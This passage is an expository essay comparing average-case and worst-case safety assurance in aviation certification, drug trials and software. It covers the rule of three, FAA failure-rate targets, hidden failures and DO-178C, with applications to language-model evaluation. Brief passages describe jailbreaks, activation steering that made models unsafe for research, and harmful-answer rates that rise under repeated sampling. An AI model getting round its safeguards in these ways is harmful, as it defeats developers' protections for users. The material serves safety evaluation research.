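# How aviation, drug regulation and software security choose between average-case and worst-case assurance, and which approach fits language models

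## What average-case and worst-case assurance mean

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a product does serious harm rarely enough, or never, under the conditions it will meet. Commercial aviation, medicine and software gather this evidence in very different ways. Aircraft makers design to meet numerical limits on the probability of failure per hour of flight. Drug regulators approve a medicine after trials on a limited number of patients, then keep looking for harms once doctors prescribe it. Software companies sell programs that almost certainly contain flaws, and fix the flaws as people report them.

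Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have not settled on a standard of their own. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these as their main evidence. The value of an evaluation depends on which of two different things the laboratory wants to prove with it.

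Average-case assurance is evidence that failures are rare enough across the conditions expected in ordinary use. Worst-case assurance is evidence that no condition within a stated set causes a failure, however unlikely the condition.

### The two risks, and a pump that passes one test and fails the other

Both ideas have a simple mathematical form. Let x be an input to the system: a dose setting, a gust of wind, a typed question. Let r(x) be the probability that the system does some defined harm when it receives x. Then

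- average-case risk = the expected value of r(x) when x follows D, the distribution of inputs in ordinary use;
- worst-case risk = the largest value of r(x) for any x in S, a stated set of inputs.

Average-case assurance is based on the harm rate, the share of uses in which the harm occurs. To calculate it, one weights each input by how often it occurs and adds the results. Worst-case assurance doesn't weight inputs by frequency, so an input that occurs once in a century counts as much as one that occurs every minute.

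An imaginary infusion pump accepts 10,000 dose settings and delivers the right dose at all but one of them. At that setting, a programming error makes it deliver ten times the right dose every time. Nurses need that setting in one infusion out of a million, so the average-case risk is one overdose per million infusions. If the hospital's limit is one per 100,000, the pump passes on that measure. But its worst-case risk over the 10,000 settings is 1, because an overdose is certain at the faulty setting, so it fails a worst-case test.

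Now suppose the manufacturer promises only that the pump is safe at the 8,000 settings meant for adults, and the faulty setting is a children's dose. The promise is true, and the pump also passes the worst-case test. A worst-case claim covers only the cases it names, so those cases are the first thing to check.

In machine learning, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, contrast an image classifier's ordinary risk, which is its average error over pictures, with its adversarial risk. Adversarial risk replaces the error on each picture with the largest error that anyone could cause by altering the picture within an allowed set of changes, typically changes too small for a person to notice. It is therefore worst-case over the alterations but still an average over the pictures.

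Robey and colleagues also propose a standard between the two, called probabilistic robustness. The designer picks a tolerance ρ and accepts the system if it fails on no more than a fraction ρ of the inputs in the set. The pump fails at one setting in 10,000, so it passes at ρ = 0.001 and fails at ρ = 0.00001. The argument for this compromise is that training a classifier against every possible alteration makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, and for some classes of problem the number of examples needed has no upper limit. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare inputs cause most of these problems. When they required robustness to 99% of alterations on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their method outperformed every other method they tried by six percentage points. The standard's weakness is that it depends on a probability distribution over the inputs, and someone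 looking for the faulty setting does not pick settings at random.

Worst-case claims are also hard to establish. An engineer can try all 10,000 settings of the pump, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has roughly 10^94 possible inputs that are just twenty pieces long. Nobody can try them all, so without a mathematical proof a tester can only search for bad inputs. Finding one proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but the worst case remains unknown if the search finds nothing.

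Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. The pump either always fails at a given setting or never does, but a model may refuse a request on Monday and comply with the identical request on Tuesday. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models that had gone through safety training. When they took one answer per request, always using the model's most probable next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These percentages may not carry over to the largest systems. But r(x) has to be a probability because, for many requests in the experiment, it was tiny but above zero.

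### The rule of three

Average-case claims rest on counting how often harm occurs. A result of zero is hard to interpret, because a tester who runs n trials and sees no harm still has to work out how high the true harm rate could be.

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less believable a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians stop at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

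(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials show no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A drug company that treats 1,500 patients and sees no case of some side effect can conclude, with that confidence, that the rate is below about 3/1,500, or one patient in 500. The exact limit is 0.1995%, compared with 0.2% from the rule. The approximation is rougher with 30 patients, for whom the rule gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%.

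Doctors have known the rule for decades but have needed reminding of it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because in the early enthusiasm for keyhole surgery some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication has shown only that the complication rate is below 5%.

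Rare harms show most clearly how limited the claim can be. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) considers a drug that its maker has tested on 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at one case per 1,000 person-years. If people who never take the drug suffer liver failure at a rate of one per 100,000 person-years, the trial has ruled out only an increase to a hundred times the normal rate or more. A drug that multiplied the risk by fifty could easily have caused no cases in the trial.

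The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of medical studies, recommends checking how thoroughly the investigators behind any report of "zero events" looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises the Bayesian objection that people misuse 3/n as an estimate when it is an upper bound. Someone who uses the upper bound in a later decision, thinking this is cautious, can make a worse decision than someone who combines the absence of events with everything else known about the risk. This objection seems right, and it matters most when n is small, but it helps little where the other knowledge is disputed.

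By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. That means 30,000 trials for a rate of one in 10,000, three million for one in a million, and three billion flight hours for aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour on its worst failures. AdvBench, a public test for language models, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them has a harm rate below about 0.57%, but only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur states the general condition that test inputs have to represent the inputs the model will receive in use.

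But people query language models billions of times a day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully, which averages one harmful answer a day. The chance of a day without any harmful answers is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. At the same rate, a billion queries a day would produce an average of a thousand harmful answers.

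*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability to estimate expected incidents, but warns that the result depends on how failure is defined. In its tests, which drew 9,000 answers from each model, Gemma almost never produced gibberish but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. The tester decides whether gibberish counts as a safety failure, and that decision changes the measured failure rate.

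### How a language model reaches its users

A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Further training on examples and ratings turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. The developer may also add filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests before they reach the model or dangerous answers before they reach the user. If the developer hosts the model on computers it controls, it can keep records of use, change a filter quickly or close an account. The developer can instead publish the weights, the numbers that are set in training and make up the model. Anyone can then download a copy and run it on their own machine, with or without the filters, and the developer cannot withdraw that copy.

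Things can go wrong at each of these layers. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes checks at three points around a small model: when a request arrives, when the system fetches documents to support its answer, and when the answer goes out. In a stress test of 600 cases, failures arose at different points along this path, not only in the final answer. Some users deliberately cause failures with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. People who hold the model's weights can cause failures without such inputs. Angell and colleagues needed unsafe versions of models for their method, so they shifted the models' internal activity in a direction computed from safe and unsafe examples, which made harmful answers much more likely. A user of a hosted service normally can't do this.

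Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* says such systems are hard to evaluate in large part because they accept a wide range of inputs and serve many uses. Nobody fixes in advance what the model is for, so the distribution D is hard to write down, and so is the set S, because almost any text is a valid input.

### Four questions for each industry

In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI brought together experts from eight fields, including civil aviation, cybersecurity and pharmaceuticals, for the case studies in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. Asking the same four questions about each field helps keep such a comparison from becoming a list of differences.

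The **exposure unit** is what a failure rate is measured per, such as a flight hour, a patient treated or a conversation. The choice of unit can make the same evidence look better or worse. In the liver example, 6,000 patients treated for six months without a case give an upper limit of one in 1,000 per person-year, or one in 2,000 per patient. A model that answers one query in 10,000 harmfully will do so in about one conversation in 500 if each conversation has twenty queries. A flaw present in a million copies of a program at once is hard to express as a rate per any such unit.

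How well an average predicts failures depends on what causes them. Averages work best when failures happen by chance, as when parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. They work nearly as well when failures come from variation between people, provided that the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug. A design error, like the one in the pump, causes a failure whenever the triggering condition occurs, so the failure rate is the rate at which that condition occurs. If the pump is moved from a general ward to a children's hospital, the old failure rate no longer applies, even though the pump hasn't changed. An opponent can bring about the triggering condition at will.

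Before release, the maker might have to show a failure rate with a stated level of confidence, or a proof that covers a stated set of conditions. If no one can measure a rate or supply a proof, the maker might instead show a record of careful work. Who judges the evidence also matters, since a regulator with the power to refuse will ask for more than a company asks of itself.

After a failure, an aviation authority can ground a fleet, a drug regulator can withdraw a drug, and a software company can release a patch. How much harm the public suffers in the meantime depends on how soon someone notices the failure and how many of the products already in use the remedy reaches. A fix to a hosted language model can reach every user within hours, but a fix to a model whose weights are on thousands of private machines reaches only the people who choose to install it.

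## How aviation sets and proves a failure target per flight hour

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that the design is safe. In the United States that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose main rule on aircraft systems, from hydraulics to autopilots, is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular, describes one way to comply, but it isn't legally binding and a maker may propose another. The circular's method is mainly average-case, because it limits how often each kind of failure may happen per flight hour. But the rule also contains worst-case requirements, and a design that breaks any of them doesn't comply, however low its average failure rates are.

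### Where one in a billion comes from

The target goes back to the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was writing the standard for Concorde. By the FAA's account, the authority started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. It roughly estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. Two more steps give the target:

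10^-6 × 1/10 = 10^-7 severe accidents per flight hour from all systems together

10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in or near it, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever faults caused it. At first the British authority limited only the total probability of all catastrophic conditions. Adding up every hazard on Concorde was onerous, so the authority assumed there were at most a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, when designers were adding more and more functions whose failure could cause a crash.

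The first two inputs are rough estimates, and the hundred is an assumption made for convenience. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a total probability of 3 × 10^-7 per flight hour, three times what the authority meant to allow. An aircraft with a hundred conditions, most of them well below the limit, would have a total well below 10^-7.

MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an essay on a mathematics website, restates the target as follows: over 10 million flight hours, a given system failure should have less than one chance in a hundred of causing a catastrophic accident. A companion essay, *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, explains why the unit is an hour. The public cares about deaths per passenger-mile. If a crash kills everyone on board, the number of passengers cancels out. Large jets all cruise at roughly 500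 miles per hour, so deaths per passenger-mile are proportional to catastrophic accidents per flight hour.

Test flights alone can't demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per flight hour. By the rule of three, that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for 100 aircraft flying day and night. But engineers can measure the failure rate of a part that breaks once in 100,000 hours, so they test the parts and calculate the probability that enough of them fail together to cause the system failure.

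### How severity sets the limit

Only the worst failures have to meet the target of 10^-9 per flight hour. Early in a design, engineers list the functions of the aircraft and of each system, and work out what would happen if a function stopped or went wrong. The severity of the effect determines the highest probability the FAA allows for that failure.

| Class | Effect | FAA's term for the allowed frequency | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
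|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10^-3, for reference only |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10^-7 |
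| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10^-9 |

The FAA treats these limits as approximate because data on part failures are rarely precise. It may accept a result up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. Each term is also defined in words. For example, an extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type.

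Sorting conditions into classes takes judgement, and moving one from hazardous to catastrophic makes its limit a hundred times stricter. Regulators disagree about where to draw the line. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that accompanied the circular. The FAA refused because this would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European definition. It had also planned to say that a "small number" of fatal injuries means one, but dropped the note after Boeing, Airbus and others called it too restrictive. Makers have read the phrase differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept this.

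The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a pilot or mechanic will make a mistake. If a warning is recognizable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the safety analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. Specialists check that assumption, sometimes in a simulator, but the final probability doesn't include the chance that a pilot misreads the warning.

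### Averaging over flights

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour of a failure condition as the predicted number of occurrences over the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

In practice engineers treat an aircraft's life as N flights of average length T. They calculate the probability P of the condition on each flight, average these probabilities and divide by T:

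average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) ÷ (N × T)

When a danger is confined to one part of the flight, dividing by flight length can make the same system pass on one aircraft and fail on another. MathPages describes a system that can fail catastrophically only in the first half hour, at a rate of 2 × 10^-8 per hour, so the risk is 10^-8 per flight. If flights last ten hours, the formula gives 10^-9 per flight hour, which just meets the target. If they last two hours, it gives 5 × 10^-9, five times the target. MathPages defends this result because the second aircraft takes off five times as often in the same number of hours, so it will have five times as many accidents.

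MathPages used a draft that European regulators adopted and the FAA did not. Under the FAA's 2024 circular, a maker can no longer spread such a risk over a long flight. If a failure matters only in certain phases, the maker divides the probability per flight by one hour, which puts both aircraft at 10^-8, ten times the limit. The older method holds deaths per mile constant across aircraft types, while the FAA's limits the danger of each takeoff. The FAA's method seems more sensible for a passenger, who goes through one takeoff however long the flight is.

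### A fault tree with two channels

To calculate P, engineers often draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down to the faults that could cause it. If several faults must all happen, they multiply the probabilities, provided the faults are independent. If any one of several combinations is enough, they add the probabilities of the combinations. Adding overstates the total a little because it counts the overlap between combinations more than once. The exact formula for 30 combinations has over a billion terms, according to MathPages, so engineers often accept the overstatement.

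Take an imaginary aircraft with two control channels, either of which can steer it alone. Losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours on average, a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and a flight lasts one hour. If both channels work at takeoff and fail independently, the probability of losing both in one flight is

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

This is ten times better than the target. Engineers multiply two failure rates they can measure to get one that nobody could measure directly, but the result is valid only if the channels fail independently.

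Now suppose that 1% of failures hit both channels, perhaps because the wiring for both runs through one compartment and a leak there soaks everything. The probability of losing both becomes

0.01 × 10^-5 = 10^-7

The chance of both channels failing independently is still 10^-10 per hour, which adds almost nothing to the total. The combined rate is now about 10^-7, a thousand times worse than before and 100 times the target of 10^-9. A third channel wouldn't help if its wiring ran through the same compartment. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce the rate only to 10^-8. The original channels would meet the target only if no more than about one failure in 10,000 affected both, and a maker would need roughly a billion hours of operation just to observe 10,000 failures.

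Makers therefore have to search for shared causes, and the FAA describes three kinds of study for doing so. Engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone to see whether equipment in one place could damage other equipment nearby. They trace what a particular outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tire or a fire, could disable at the same time. They also check whether one mistake in specification, manufacture or maintenance could affect parts that the fault tree treats as independent. These studies rarely produce a probability, but they support the assumption that failures are independent, which lets engineers multiply their probabilities.

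A hidden failure can spoil the same design in another way. Let the channels be fully independent again, but suppose that nothing warns the crew when the second one fails. Mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Right after a test, the chance that it has already failed is close to zero. Right before the next test, the chance is 10^-5 × 1,000, or 1%. Over the whole interval it averages half of that, 0.5%, as MathPages shows for any single hidden failure with a constant rate. The probability of losing both channels is then about

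0.005 × 10^-5 = 5 × 10^-8

This is fifty times the target, although neither part has become less reliable. Testing the second channel every 20 hours would bring the average down to 10^-9. A better solution is a monitor that reports the failure as soon as it happens.

### The single-failure rule

The leak in the example would violate section 25.1309 even if it happened only once in a trillion hours. Under the FAA's single-failure rule, the designer must assume that any one element, component or connection fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and the result must not be catastrophic. This is a worst-case requirement over the set of all single failures.

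The FAA's definition of a single failure extends this set considerably by including any group of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent of each other. The two channels therefore count as one part until the maker has shown that no common cause can disable both. In an ordinary probability calculation, by contrast, an analyst who knows of no common cause might put its probability at zero.

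Regulators judged early aircraft by whether they could survive one fault. The FAA added probabilities later to deal with more complex systems, and meant them to supplement engineering judgement. Neither British regulators nor the FAA ever let a maker use 10^-9 to excuse a catastrophic single failure. This makes sense because nobody can observe the rate if a maker claims that one part fails once in a billion hours. If the claim is instead that two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, other engineers can check the rates against service records and inspect the argument that they fail independently.

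Some makers consider the rule too strict. When the FAA wrote a new requirement on how system failures affect the loads on an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted to leave out single failures that a maker had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with the FAA that single failures should count whatever their probability. The FAA kept them in, partly to match its other rules and partly because it had concluded that leaving them out would reduce safety. The equivalent European rule doesn't mention single failures explicitly, and the FAA lists this as a significant difference between the two standards.

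A maker can leave a failure out of the stated set if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but the FAA forbids using probabilities to make that case. The FAA also accepts some protective equipment without a backup, such as the system that detects and puts out a fire in the cargo hold. A fire there happens on about four flights in 100 million, so a failure of the equipment would rarely coincide with a fire. Any single failure that removes this protection must still meet the standard for a major condition.

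### How an average hides the risk of one flight

With the hidden failure, the two-channel aircraft had an average risk of 5 × 10^-8 per flight, but no actual flight has that risk. On 199 flights out of 200, both channels work at takeoff, and the probability of losing both is 10^-10. On the remaining flight, the second channel is already dead, and the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-5, a hundred thousand times higher. That flight carries almost all the risk, and its pilots have no way of knowing it. MathPages uses the aviation term "specific risk" for the worry that a low average conceals a few very dangerous flights.

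Before the 2024 rule, the FAA could certify an aircraft on which a hidden failure might combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA says inadequate standards for hidden failures contributed to some past accidents and incidents. Makers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise keep them as brief as possible. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring, then checks at power-up, then scheduled maintenance at long intervals. If the safety case depends on a scheduled check, that check becomes mandatory maintenance.

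Further limits apply in addition to the 10^-9 target when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. First, the maker must show that adding a monitor or a further backup is impractical. Second, if the hidden failure has already happened, the remaining risk of a catastrophe must be no more than about 10^-5 per flight hour. Third, the probability that the hidden failure is present, which engineers calculate by multiplying its failure rate by the time between checks, must not exceed 1/1,000. Where several such pairs have a part in common, engineers add the probabilities of the other parts before comparing them with these limits.

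In the two-channel example, testing every 1,000 hours makes the probability of the hidden failure 1/100, which is ten times too high. Testing every 100 hours meets the 1/1,000 limit, and the remaining channel meets the 10^-5 limit. But the average is still 5 × 10^-9, so the design misses the original target. The FAA makes the same point with different figures. If the probability of the hidden failure is 1/1,000, the rate of the remaining failure can be at most 10^-6 per hour. If the remaining failure occurs at 10^-5 per hour, the probability of the hidden one can be at most 1/10,000.

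A design can also meet the average target but exceed the limits on hidden failures. In an FAA example, a fault tree has seven combinations of faults for a flight of two and a half hours. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour, which is within the target. The design still doesn't comply, because one combination includes a part that fails at 4 × 10^-6 per hour and is checked only every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has a hidden failure is 4/1,000, which is over the limit. In another combination, the hidden failure is very rare, but the part left working fails at 2 × 10^-5 per hour, twice the limit.

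These limits still allow wide differences in risk between flights. On an aircraft that meets them all, a flight with a hidden failure may carry a risk of 10^-5 per hour, ten thousand times the average target. The FAA tolerates this because such flights are few and because it has already required the manufacturer to look for a way to avoid the situation. The FAA had first proposed applying the 1/1,000 limit to every significant hidden failure. Manufacturers objected, including Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics and complained that the limit would cover even failures that are dangerous only in combination with several others. The FAA moved the broader limit into its guidance. It also exempted designs that would meet the probability target with the hidden failure already present, which is itself a worst-case test.

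Differences in flight length can distort the average too. Suppose half of an aircraft's flights last one hour and half last nine, so the average is five. With two independent channels that both work at takeoff, the probability of losing both grows with the square of the flight's length, from 10^-10 on a one-hour flight to 81 × 10^-10 on a nine-hour flight. A calculation for a five-hour flight gives 5 × 10^-10 per hour, but averaging over the real flights gives 8.2 × 10^-10. MathPages notes that the standard method ignores this variation, but the FAA requires a better model where the difference would be significant. Its example is a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average.

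### What the target does not promise

The FAA warns that quantitative values such as 10^-9 "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". An accident rate counts crashes from every cause, whereas the target applies to a single failure condition. The British authority started from an accident rate of 10^-6 per hour, a thousand times the limit for one condition. Even a hundred conditions at the limit would add up to only a tenth of that accident rate. The British attributed the other nine tenths of accidents to causes other than system design, and those accidents could continue as before even if a maker met every target exactly.

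If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours over its life, a catastrophic failure condition at the limit has an expected count of 0.1, so it is reasonable not to anticipate it. But if a design had a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the expected count would be ten, and several of the failures would probably occur even though each one is unlikely.

The FAA treats meeting the numerical target as evidence of compliance, but not necessarily sufficient evidence. It will not accept a calculated 10^-9 if experience shows that the failure can occur. Makers have to justify their assumptions and the sources of their failure rates. If they cannot validate an important assumption, they have to add a margin or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. The numbers also cover only hazards that are "statistically controllable". The FAA does not assign probabilities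 to software errors, which it handles through checks on development, and it excludes sabotage from its list of outside events.

The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record reflects the whole method, which combines the probability limits with the single-failure rule, the search for shared causes and the judgement of experienced engineers. It is little evidence of how safe aircraft would be if makers only had to meet the 10^-9 limit by calculation. Another industry that adopted only the number could not cite aviation's record as evidence that it works.

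The FAA doesn't apply the probability limits to some equipment. An evacuation can begin in so many ways that the agency could not define scenarios for testing certain cabin safety equipment against section 25.1309, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. Brake failures also happen in circumstances too varied for anyone to determine their frequency or outcome systematically. The FAA therefore limits the effect of a single failure in the brake system, which may at most double the aircraft's stopping distance.

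## How aviation treats software errors and deliberate attack

The FAA's probability target covers parts that break, but not software errors or sabotage. The FAA assesses software by how carefully the maker specified, wrote and checked it. For attacks through an aircraft's data networks, the agency asks how an intruder could get in and what harm could follow.

### Why nobody can test software to one failure in a billion hours

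Software doesn't wear out. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, pointed out that a software fault is present from the start. Failures still look random, because a flight supplies inputs in an unpredictable order and only some of them trigger the fault. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

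1 − (1 − p)^(K × t)

Software in use has a failure rate, which a tester could in principle measure. A flight-control program reads input about ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to 10^-9, the probability p of failure on each input can be no more than about 2.8 × 10^-15.

To show a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a whole ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure is too little evidence for a good estimate of the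 rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a Bayesian route. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the observer should then put the probability that it runs for another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Claiming more from a short test requires strong confidence in the program from another source.

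One way engineers have tried to shorten the test is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers repair it, then extrapolate the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a line to data like these for six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures, and removing one barely improves reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

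Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million-year wait shrinks to 1.3 years. A flight-control program already receives inputs about as fast as a tester can supply them. Faster computers have since made far longer simulations practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, but say that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is right and whether the test recognizes a wrong answer.

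Aviation's usual method is to multiply the failure rates of independent channels. For software, this means that three teams write the same program and a majority vote decides each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Separate casings and power supplies make independence plausible for hardware, but programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

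Testing can't confirm that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Assuming independence, an analyst would predict joint failures at a rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour. If the real rate were 10^-7, a hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the analyst would publish a figure about 300 times too low.

These arguments seem decisive against measuring a rate of 10^-9 before release. They don't show that software fails more often than that.

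### Development assurance

The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. For complex ones, engineers may be unable to list all the states a system can be in, or may face too many tests to run. The FAA's substitute is development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. Under the FAA's definitions, an error can cause a failure but isn't one itself, so a fault tree may give probabilities for broken parts but none for mistakes in the code.

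The usual guidelines for software are DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards body, published in December 2011. According to *What is DO-178C?*, a page from the programming-tools company AdaCore, DO-178C changed the core of its predecessor, DO-178B, only modestly. It also added supplements on newer techniques, such as formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a program.

The guidelines sort software into five levels by the worst effect its failure could have. They set objectives for each level and leave the maker to choose how to meet them. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the number of objectives in DO-178B:

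| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 |
| C | Major | 57 |
| D | Minor | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | None |

At Level A, the maker must document its plans, requirements and designs, review them, and control every change. It must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. People outside the development team must do some of this work.

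Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests have to show that each condition in every decision the program makes can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is on. Three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the pressure condition false, and only the pump condition false. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as eleven tests can satisfy the criterion.

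Engineers must derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests reach. Rushby sees two further benefits in this. Engineers have to write requirements about as detailed as the code, or the tests won't cover it. They also find code that no test reaches, which may not implement any requirement and could do something unexpected in flight.

This is a worst-case standard over a small stated set, the conditions in each decision, but it doesn't cover every input. The valve program could pass all three tests and still go wrong at one pressure, like the infusion pump with its single faulty setting.

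### Whether careful work shows a low failure rate

Littlewood and Strigini objected to this arrangement from the start. They argued that aviation demands a very low failure probability, can't prove that it has achieved one, and so accepts a different, insufficient kind of evidence. They considered it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of the risk analysis uses them.

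They also calculated how little a good record proves about a method of development. Suppose a method has produced n programs and all n were reliable enough. Starting from no prior knowledge, the probability that the next one will be reliable enough is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 20 successes, the estimated chance that the next program will also succeed is 21/22, or about 95%. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes, and the makers would need a way to know that each earlier program had been reliable enough.

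There is little data on whether the stricter levels work better. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) found no public evidence of the defect rate that any level achieves. He cited one analysis of aircraft software in which Level A and Level B code did not differ significantly in anomaly rate. He proposed an experiment in which separate teams would check the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects they found.

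Rushby asks how more evidence that a program is correct can support a claim that it fails less often. The answer he favours is that the evidence bears on the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. If that probability is 99.9%, the chance that the program never fails in service is at least 99.9%, whether the fleet flies a million hours or a billion. If an imperfect version would fail once in a million hours, the expected rate is

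0.001 × 10^-6 = 10^-9 per hour

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view in 2011. The approach explains what the extra work at Level A could achieve, and it avoids the billion-hour test. But the 99.9% is a judgement, and by their own formula it would be hard to support with data.

Defenders of DO-178B can point to its service record. Rushby and Daniels both reported that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, and Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jets in use. This record is strong evidence about past software as a whole. If those aircraft had flown a billion hours, the rule of three would put the rate of software-caused crashes below 3 × 10^-9 per hour, well under the 10^-7 that the British authority allowed for all systems.

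The safety record is much weaker evidence about the next program, and it doesn't show how much the guidelines contributed compared with other safeguards. Rushby credits thorough accident investigation, a small number of experienced companies, and aircraft designs that change only every 10 or 20 years. He also mentions the engineers who check compliance on the FAA's behalf while working for the manufacturers. They know the systems better than outsiders would, though the arrangement may look like a conflict of interest. Daniels also credits pilots. When a unit supplying flight data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that an industry that doesn't know why its method works could drop an essential part of it.

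### The Boeing 737 MAX
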